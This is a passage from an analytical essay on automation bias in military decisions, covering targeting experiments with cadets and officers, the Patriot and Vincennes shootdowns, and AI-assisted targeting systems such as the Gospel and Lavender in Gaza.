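Once Kahn and colleagues accounted for participants' group, background in AI did not significantly predict how often they followed wrong advice. If the cadets' advantage does come from training, it may come more from training in military identification tasks or careful decision-making than from knowledge of AI. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

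The experiment also does not show whether mistakes favor force over restraint. The published error rates combine friendly aircraft that people called hostile with hostile aircraft that they called friendly, and the task ended before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

### A little knowledge of AI

The young members of the public came from a larger experiment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports on 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only urban residents. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know almost nothing about AI to tend to reject its advice, those who know a little to trust it too much, and those who know a lot to come closer to the right level of trust. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who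 know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They report that the results strongly support their theory, particularly the part about background in AI.

The curve raises the worry that a short course that takes soldiers from no knowledge of AI to a little might make them more deferential to it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. They also had few real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions on the AI knowledge quiz correctly, so the top of the scale depended mostly on familiarity with AI and experience using it.

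Expertise in the task may matter too. In a controlled experiment on advice from an AI agent, Hood (2023) found that people who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept the agent's recommendations when it presented them differently each time. People who considered themselves experts were reluctant to engage with more sophisticated algorithms, even though experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI gave more explainable recommendations. Experience may therefore lead analysts to resist an AI's good advice as well as its bad advice.

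### Australian cadets and an unfamiliar camera

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers decide whether to shoot. Each cadet played a gunner who used a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on foot. In clips of about 20 seconds, a person of unknown allegiance appeared and produced an object. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

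In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothing had a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman had a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels like those from object-recognition software. Each cadet saw 12 clips.

The first 54 cadets watched clear video, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the correct decision. The researchers suspected that the scenes were too easy to interpret, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

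The object mattered a great deal. Dobos and colleagues published the coefficients of their statistical model, a logistic regression, which gives the log-odds of a correct decision (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). For the rifle and camera clips in clear video, with clothing and labels held at their average, the model is:

log-odds of a correct decision = 0.84 − 1.72 × D

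D is −1 for a rifle and +1 for a camera. The log-odds of a correct decision are therefore 2.56 for a rifle (a 93% chance) and −0.88 for a camera (29%). The correct decision was to spare a person with a camera, so the cadets shot that person about 71% of the time. The same calculation for the other clips gives the rest of this table.

| Object | Correct decision | Chance of a correct decision, clear video | Chance of a correct decision, blurred video |
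|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 93% | 82% |
| Camera | Hold fire | 29% | 14% |
| Gun | Shoot | 96% | 98% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 94% | 87% |

These percentages are calculated from the coefficients, but published figures support them. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, the full report on the experiments, gives 93.69% for the rifle and 32.14% for the camera in clear video when the person wears military clothing and the labels are incorrect. The model reproduces both figures to within rounding.

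The report's percentages for the clear-video round make more sense as shares of the decisions that the cadets took. On that reading, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they held fire and 68.9% of the time when they shot, so nearly a third of their shots hit an unarmed person. In the blurred round the share was 37%. The report's text instead states that cadets in the clear-video round were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot, which it interprets as a tendency to hesitate. But half of the clips showed an unarmed person, so these rates would imply an overall accuracy of about 82%, whereas the report gives 77.6%. They also conflict with the results for the camera.

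Automation did not cause most of these errors. In clear video with no labels, cadets shot the person with the camera about 68% of the time, by the model's estimate. This supports Heller's point that people make serious mistakes without a machine prompting them, and these mistakes clearly leaned toward force. But nearly all the mistakes in clear video involved the camera. The researchers attribute them to its unusual shape, and the same cadets shot a person with a phone only about 6% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat a strange object near their colleagues than of how often soldiers shoot civilians.

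The camera clips also show how ignoring a machine can lead to unnecessary force. Even when a correct label gave the cadets the information they needed, they still shot about 71% of the time, according to the model. Less sceptical cadets would have spared some of those people. The cadets had reason to be sceptical, though. About half of the labels were wrong, which made the labels useless overall, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

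The lack of a statistically significant result doesn't prove that the labels had no effect. Given the model's uncertainty, correct labels could have changed the share of cadets who spared the person with the camera from 29% to anywhere between about 22% and 38%. The estimate for the blurred round, which had half as many cadets, was even less precise. An earlier pilot study by the same team, with weaker controls, had suggested that labels do influence such decisions.

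### What officers say they would trust

American officers have also expressed a good deal of scepticism in surveys. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and received nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against a powerful adversary and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy, its purpose, how much control people kept and how many civilians it killed. This makes it possible to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

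Civilian deaths had the largest effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, a technology that caused the most deaths scored 0.31 lower than one that caused at most two. Average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when international rules governed its use. It made little difference whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology.

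The next month Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he reports that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, especially if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. If that attitude carries over into their work, some future commanders may knowingly accept thresholds that allow more false positives, even if they don't believe the machine's mistakes.

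These results don't show how the same officers would behave in front of a targeting display. The survey gave them a system's accuracy and the number of civilians it had killed. An analyst reviewing a single nominated target doesn't know whether the nomination is correct or who will die. An officer who distrusts a system in general could still accept its recommendation because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

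People also misjudge how much a machine influences them. After watching clear clips with incorrect labels, Australian cadets said the labels had affected their decision negatively in 34% of cases and positively in 19%, although the labels had no measurable effect on accuracy. Glickman and Sharot's participants, by contrast, underestimated the influence of a biased algorithm.

### Why the experiments disagree

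One obvious difference between the experiments is whether participants could check the advice for themselves.

| Experiment | Could people check the advice? | How often was it right? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone strikes | No, they had to rely on memory | 50% | Changed their identification in 58–67% of disagreements |
| Tissue samples | Yes, the sample stayed on the screen | 83% | Followed 22–37% of wrong recommendations |
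| Aircraft (West Point cadets) | Yes, in the easier rounds | 50% | Followed wrong advice in about 8% of the rounds that had it |
| Rifles, cameras, guns and phones (Australian cadets) | Yes, but less easily in blurred clips | 50% of labels | Showed no detectable effect of labels |

People deferred to the machine most when they had only a fading memory to compare with its advice. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust what they see for themselves more than second-hand information. The blurred clips directly tested whether people defer more when a scene is ambiguous, and the labels still had no significant effect. But 27 cadets are too few to settle the question, and the blurring lowered overall accuracy only from 77.6% to 69.4%. More cadets said the labels had influenced them when the video was blurred than when it was clear. A better test would give all participants the same task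 and remove the image for half of them before they received the advice.

A gunner watching a person on video can compare a label with the scene, as the Australian cadets could. An air-defence operator sees a radar track, which already depends on software, and an analyst who receives a score calculated from thousands of phone records has no scene to look at. The drone experiments may therefore be a better guide to those two jobs, even though their participants were civilians.

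The machine's reliability could also matter. People soon stop trusting advice that is wrong half the time if they can see the errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A good classifier might go weeks without an obvious mistake, so its operators would have little reason to watch for one. Both cadet experiments used very unreliable advisers, so they may underestimate how much soldiers would defer to a system that usually works. The Australian researchers recommend repeating their experiment with labels that are right 80% of the time.

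Warnings don't explain much of the disagreement. The Australian researchers told cadets that labels could be incorrect, and they suspect that this led some to ignore the labels entirely, but they couldn't test the idea because they warned every cadet. The robot in the drone experiments also told participants that it could make mistakes, and they deferred to it anyway. Vicente and Matute tested warnings and found that they helped only partly.

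Military status does not reliably protect people from bad advice, as the cadets and officers in *Split-Second Decisions* showed. West Point cadets did better than the public, but no experiment has randomly assigned soldiers to AI training and measured how often they accept wrong advice.

Time pressure may make soldiers defer more to the machine, but the evidence is mixed. Many of the Australian cadets found the clips slow and felt no urgency, so they would have had time to rely on their own eyes. But the West Point cadets had only seven or ten seconds and still rejected most wrong advice, and time pressure did not increase deference in *Split-Second Decisions*. The West Point experiment paired shorter limits with more obscured aircraft, so it can't separate the effect of haste from that of ambiguity. Researchers have not tested what happens when a soldier has to make hundreds of such decisions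 in one shift.

Experiments that compare a machine with a person have also produced conflicting results. Israeli personnel preferred the human source, West Point cadets treated the two about equally, and Glickman and Sharot's participants followed an AI much more readily than another person. The Israeli result fits the idea that people follow whichever source seems more competent, because the human source was a trained intelligence officer. That idea would also explain why the gap disappeared when participants received more detail, since they had less need to judge the source once they could judge the evidence.

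High stakes may make people more cautious about machines. In the Israeli experiment, aversion to the machine was strongest when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. But participants in the drone experiments deferred to the machine after seeing pictures of children and of the destruction a strike can cause. Awareness of the stakes may not be enough to make people resist a machine, particularly when they have no other evidence to rely on.

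Finally, participants may have been more careful because they knew that researchers were watching. Another reader of Schneier's post suggested this about the Israeli personnel, whose apparent caution is hard to reconcile with press reports that operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Being watched could well have this effect, since people check automation more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. But participants in the drone experiments also knew that they were in a study, so this can't be the whole explanation. None of the three military studies tested it, but an army could do so by hiding false nominations in routine exercises and comparing analysts who know that someone will review their decisions with analysts who don't.

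## Air-defence shootdowns

Air-defence crews have shared firing decisions with machines in combat for decades, and investigators have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes almost second by second. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft that had been misidentified as enemy missiles. In the better-documented case, the crew accepted the software's wrong classification. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after relying on mistaken reports from one another, even though their combat system was tracking it accurately.

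### A symbol on a radar screen

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. A British board of inquiry had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

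The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

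The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types that exist worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's IFF check also added less than it seemed to, because the software had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile.

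A hypothetical example shows why broad criteria matter. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly each day, and one flight in 10,000 both fails to answer a challenge and matches the criteria, which produces a false alarm every ten days on average. If the enemy fires one real anti-radiation missile a month, about three in four alarms are false, even though the software is wrong about only 0.01% of friendly flights. A crew can't tell from a symbol how likely an alarm is to be false, and the board found that these operators' training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

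Patriot crews also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile.

The crew also lacked information that other units had. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

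The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without the usual links to its headquarters, but the word can be mistaken for a reference to automation. FlightGlobal reported that being restricted to "autonomous mode" led the system to misclassify the Tornado. The board instead attributed the misclassification to the broad criteria and the missing IFF reply, and said the battery's isolation made it harder for the crew to notice the mistake. The case partly supports the critics' first premise, that automation removes or reshapes relevant information. The symbol reshaped what the crew knew, but the air picture was missing because equipment had not arrived, and a battery without automation would have lacked it too.

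### Two batteries that agreed

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had named avoiding Patriots as a top concern, at a time when more than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day.

According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries told a command centre they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. The centre then ordered the battery that appeared to be the missile's target to launch status. US Central Command's published summary does not explain why both batteries were wrong. Their agreement must have reassured the centre, but batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake.

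It is unclear how much a person still had to decide after that order. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of operators' roles in air defence, says that the US Army used Patriots in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. In that mode, the system can fire without further human action once an operator has set it to "ready". If the battery near Karbala was in automatic mode, the order to launch status may have been the last human decision, and the people who gave it had only the batteries' reports to rely on. But the British board wrote that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves and had a minute to consider it. A person therefore had to act before that missile could launch, either because the battery was not in automatic mode or because its launchers were not yet set to ready.

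Sharkey cites the two shootdowns, which he misdates to 2004, as examples of errors that occur when operators have to veto an attack quickly. This doesn't fit the Tornado case well, because the operators had to choose to fire, and the aircraft would have been safe if they had done nothing. Time pressure mattered, but the board listed it as part of firing doctrine and training, which was one of eight contributory factors. The F/A-18 may be a better example, but only if someone had a real chance to stop the launch.

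The pressure to trust the machine came partly from the Army. Bode and Watts report that between the two wars it became so confident in automatic mode that it reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision about the Tornado. According to official figures from the 1991 war, Patriots destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report later put the overall figure below 9%. Vallor worries that operators will lose their skills because machines leave them too little to practise on, but in this case the Army chose to do less to develop those skills because it thought the machine had made them unnecessary.

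Requiring a person to authorise each shot is meant to catch such mistakes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) calls this requirement a "natural fail-safe" because the operator can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. The Patriot crew did not prevent the first wrong shot. Authorising shots one at a time can still limit the number of mistakes by a single battery, but it does not correct the same weakness in other batteries. Two days after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. The F/A-18 was shot down eight days later.

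### What the Aegis system showed

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes destroyed the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the Navy had never advertised the ship's Aegis combat system as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not even tell how large an aircraft was. This contradicts what people often say about the case, which is that the machine was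 right and the crew overruled it. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

Aegis's measurements were accurate. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators recovered the system's data tapes and compared them with what the crew had reported and remembered.

| | What the crew reported | What the tapes showed |
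|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | Only Mode III, code 6760 |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots at launch |

These measurements were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Airliners reply in Mode III, but the Navy had seen Iranian military aircraft use it too and follow commercial air routes. A steady climb was better evidence, because an aircraft about to attack the ship would be less likely to keep climbing. Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired.

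Human operators entered the labels on the displays. One classified the aircraft as "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it flew out over the water. About three minutes later, another tagged it as an F-14 on one of the large screens in front of the captain. From then on, the crew saw a definite label instead of uncertain evidence. Critics see the same danger in machine classification.

### How the crew came to see a fighter

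The F-14 report began with a badly designed control. The ship's identification supervisor used a separate device to read IFF replies from a chosen area of sky. When the supervisor selected the airliner's track, the tracking symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area being read stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply the supervisor saw probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft might be an F-14. A colleague challenged the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, but the crew did not change the identification.

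The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after its captain held fire. Commanders then received more latitude to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft in the previous month, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. The crew also took the airliner's silence as a bad sign, though its pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency.

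In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, who helped track aircraft, began to report that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's own console showed it climbing. Worried that the gunboats were distracting senior officers, the coordinator repeated the warnings at every opening on the circuit and was eventually shouting. The captain's chief air-defence adviser passed on the false report without looking at the display in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he was using could not show altitude in real time.

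A Navy medical team suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the expected attack, the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin hopes machines will avoid. Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator may simply have called out the falling distance to the aircraft, and that listeners took the numbers for altitude. Bode and Watts point to the airliner's track number, which the system had changed from 4474 to 4131. The old number passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Fogarty's team found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the old one. The tapes show an operator doing so for five seconds, about two minutes before launch. The aircraft with the old number was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew reported for the airliner. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the automatic change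 of number could have misled somebody.

On the Vincennes, colleagues mostly made one another more certain, rather than restraining one another as the critics expect. One officer did jump up and tell the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The restraint came from the captain, who had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles. He held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals of the kind an attacker might use, and he fired only when it was about ten miles away.

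### Opposite mistakes

Operators should distinguish what a machine measures from what it infers. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude, and its crew should have believed the reading. The Patriot software inferred from a flight path that an object was a missile, and the accuracy of that inference depended on the criteria it used. A general rule to trust the machine more would probably have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, and a rule to trust it less might have saved only the Tornado.

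| | Tornado, 2003 | Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's output | A wrong classification | Accurate measurements, without an identification |
| What people did | Accepted the classification | Reported a false code and a false descent |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Under four minutes from the captain's first warning, less than one at the end |
| What hid the truth | Broad criteria, a faulty transponder, no wider air picture | Expectation of attack, awkward displays, confident colleagues |

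In both cases, the force had access to facts that would have stopped an informed person from firing. Other coalition units had more complete information about the air traffic over Kuwait, and a console a few feet from the captain showed the airliner's altitude. Both shootdowns therefore count as unnecessary force, whether or not anyone broke the law. They also support the critics' second premise, that operators don't restore what is missing. But only the Tornado shootdown is a plausible case of deference to a machine, and even there the crew made a check, which gave the wrong result.

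Bode and Watts also examine two later disasters in which the operators' isolation seems to have mattered. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without its usual command and radar vehicles, and experts think the operators probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. In 2020 an Iranian Tor crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. According to an Iranian commander, the air-defence network had repeatedly warned its units of incoming cruise missiles, and the operator, who had about ten seconds to decide, could not reach superiors for permission to fire.

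Nobody has established which mode either system was in. Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because its software would not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile. If so, fear of attack and a broken communications link were enough to cause the disaster without a misclassification by the software. Replacing the software's judgement with a person's would not have helped the operator in that case, but access to civil air traffic data might have.

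### How the operator's job has changed

Bode and Watts looked beyond individual accidents and catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems from around the world to find out what operators are normally expected to do. They conclude that operators have moved from actively controlling weapons to passively supervising them, and that their remaining role is minimal yet "impossibly complex". An operator may have nothing to do for hours and then have to judge within seconds whether a system with thousands of hidden rules has made a mistake.

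In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems in the catalogue, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. That is too little time for anyone to investigate an ambiguous track. The important human decision is therefore whether to switch the system to automatic mode, and an operator has to make it before knowing which aircraft will appear.

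Bode and Watts argue that decades of such practice have established an unspoken norm, under which governments consider a reduced human role appropriate. The catalogue is good evidence that systems with these functions are widespread, but weaker evidence of how crews use them. It relies on public sources, including manufacturers' descriptions, and Bode and Watts note that arms companies tend to play up autonomy. A system that can fire automatically may be used mostly in manual mode. The study also doesn't compare accident rates between more and less automated systems, so it can't show that a smaller human role leads to more wrongful shootdowns.

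Automation can also give operators more information and more time. The maker of the Crotale, a French short-range system, says a newer infrared camera lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, where radar showed only that something was flying. Long-range radar can give a crew more time to check. Crowe described this as one of the main advantages of Aegis, but the Vincennes lost much of it by operating so close to an airport.

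### What accident reports leave open

An investigation can establish the order of events in detail. Fogarty's team could match warnings, altitudes and button presses to particular minutes, and often seconds, because Aegis had recorded them. Without the tapes, the Navy might still believe that the airliner was diving. Several crew members sincerely remembered a low altitude. One operator could not forget seeing 7,800 feet when the airliner was ten miles away, although the tapes showed it above 12,900 feet then. Another remembered 7,800 feet at six miles. The investigators traced that second memory to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after a missile hit it, when it was falling.

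Early official accounts of shootdowns can be unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the airliner was diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. The final record is also incomplete, because investigators could not recover what the captain and his senior advisers did at their consoles and had no access to the airliner's flight recorders.

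Reports are less reliable when they assign blame. Time headlined its report on leaks from the Vincennes investigation *Blaming Men Not Machines*, but the investigators also recommended changes to the large screens and to the IFF device, which had stayed set to receive signals from the wrong place. Two inquiries into the Tornado shootdown shared their evidence. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, mostly about the Patriot and how the coalition used it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American officials attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's failed transponder. Both accounts fit the facts, but each emphasises the other country's equipment.

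A collection of accidents also can't provide an error rate. Bode and Watts report that Patriots fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion, so the two shootdowns were 18% of engagements. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2% to 52%. The rate also depends on whether one counts engagements or flights. If 1,000 aircraft a day flew over Iraq in the first two weeks, the Patriots shot down about one in 7,000, though many of those aircraft never came near a battery. Neither figure includes the false alarms that crews correctly ignored, because there is no inquiry when an aircraft lands safely.

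A record made up only of shootdowns can't show whether errors lean toward force, which is the critics' third premise. Crews can also err by holding fire, as the Stark's did, and the 37 deaths on that ship helped create the rules and the fear under which the Vincennes's crew fired a year later. The famous cases also don't show whether the problem is getting better. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, a US cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, but one more accident is little evidence of a trend without a count of the occasions on which one could have happened.

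The hardest thing to establish is whether the Vincennes would have fired without its crew's mistakes. Three senior officers reviewed the evidence and disagreed about which mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the altitude would have been decisive, and pointed out that without the F-14 report the aircraft would still have been labelled "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the rule that treated unidentified aircraft as hostile by default did more to cause the shootdown than any misreading of a screen.

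The closest comparison is the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away that did not have Aegis. Its captain was watching the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a routine flight carrying pilgrims. Differences other than automation may explain the captain's better decision. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was on course to pass it rather than flying straight toward it. The captain also considered how poorly suited an F-14 was to attacking ships, so he was not convinced that he had to fire even when the airliner was misidentified as one.

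## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia, Syria and Iran

Mistaken strikes on people on the ground are harder to detect than the shooting down of an airliner, which leaves wreckage and a passenger list. An army may never learn that it struck the wrong person, and when outsiders suspect a mistake, the army usually holds the only records. Public knowledge of AI-assisted targeting comes mostly from leaks, casualty counts by monitoring groups and official denials. These sources show fairly clearly that software sped up the choice of targets in Gaza and Iran, but they are much weaker evidence that operators deferred to it. In Gaza and Somalia, commanders also relaxed the rules for attack at about the time the software came into heavy use.

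### What the Gospel and Lavender produced

The Israeli military has used two systems in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to the enemy. It recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender is a database that links individual men to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

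The Israeli military set up a targeting division in 2019 to keep the air force from running out of targets, as it had in the 2014 war in Gaza. The division uses the Gospel. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the military until 2023, said that the division produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021 and that the military attacked half of them. Analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

Kohavi's comparison probably overstates what the software did by itself, because the division also employed hundreds of soldiers. By other estimates, the Gospel produced about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war, or fewer than 20 a day. That is still more than a hundred times the old rate. In the war that began in October 2023, the division had identified more than 12,000 targets by early November, and by December the military said it had struck more than 22,000. Nobody outside the military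 knows how many of these came from the Gospel.

After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. Without examples of rejected targets, a classifier can't easily learn to rule out similar ones, so it will tend to propose too many. This is one of the few pieces of field evidence for the critics' third premise, that errors tend to favor the use of force. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed the problem, but no public data show whether it did.

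Software may also control what analysts see. In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz described internal military documents about a system called Server in the Sky, which runs on computers aboard Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets in the drone's video and determines whether to relay the information to command centres or troops. Analysts can't question a scene if the system doesn't send it to them. But the documents describe what the system can do, not how often it filters out something that mattered, and it could leave out a fighter as easily as a child.

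### Twenty seconds for each name

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that shared the testimony with The Guardian in 2024. They said that Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 men, and that the military approved its widespread use after finding it 90% accurate on a sample. In earlier wars, officers discussed each identification and a legal adviser signed off on it. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders wanted more targets, faster. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and having "zero added-value as a human".

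If the 90% figure held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 men on it did not belong there. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, which six analysts could finish within a week. Checking each name for 20 minutes, as the careful reviewer did in the invented town, would take more than 12,000 hours.

This is the strongest evidence of deference from any recent war, but nobody has published the most important figure, the share of wrong names that officers rejected. In twenty seconds, an officer might be able to catch an obvious error, such as a record that belongs to a different man with the same name, but nothing else.

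The testimony also suggests an explanation other than automation bias. Another officer said that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and time, so "you're willing to take the margin of error". This officer seems to have approved names knowing that some were wrong. If so, the officer trusted Lavender about the right amount but accepted a lower standard of proof for killing someone.

The military disputes much of this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that the database only helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Such a requirement is compatible with the officers' account, because people under pressure can barely carry out a check that a directive requires. But the two sides contradict each other about whether officers used the database as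 a list of people to attack.

| Point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel recommends targets to analysts | Documented | Public statements by Kohavi and the military |
| Lavender exists as a database | Documented | The military confirms a database but disputes the description |
| Lavender listed 37,000 men and was 90% accurate in a sample | Alleged | Anonymous officers |
| An officer approved targets in 20 seconds | Alleged | One of those officers |
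| Lavender identified people to attack | Disputed | The officers affirm it and the military denies it |
| Analysts verified each target independently | Disputed | The military cites its directives, and officers describe a token check |

### The limits that commanders set

Much of the killing attributed to Lavender depended on human decisions. An official who had worked on targeting in earlier Gaza operations told The Guardian that the military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, but believed that it now attacked suspected operatives' homes regardless of rank. Two of the six officers said that the military typically used unguided bombs against low-ranking men, which destroyed whole houses and killed everyone inside. One reason was that precision bombs were too scarce to use on unimportant people. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked suspects until they reached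 home, where they were easier to hit.

+972 also reported that the rules allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. In December 2024, a separate New York Times investigation reported that the military had issued an order within hours of the Hamas attack that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, far more than they could usually risk before. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said its forces followed the law.

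An example with invented figures shows how much such limits can matter. A database names 100 men, 90 of whom are militants. The military bombs all 100 at home, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians in total, including the ten men who were not militants. A perfect reviewer would remove those ten men from the list, reducing the total to 450. If the review stayed as careless as before but commanders made officers wait until at most one bystander was at risk, the total would fall to 110 or fewer.

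Staff could generally see the risk to bystanders. The Guardian reported that each target's file gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill, and that staff knew this in advance. A military source described an algorithm that estimated how many people remained in a building and showed the result as green, yellow or red. A colour is less precise than a number, since four people and fourteen may both be yellow, but someone in the military had set the threshold for yellow.

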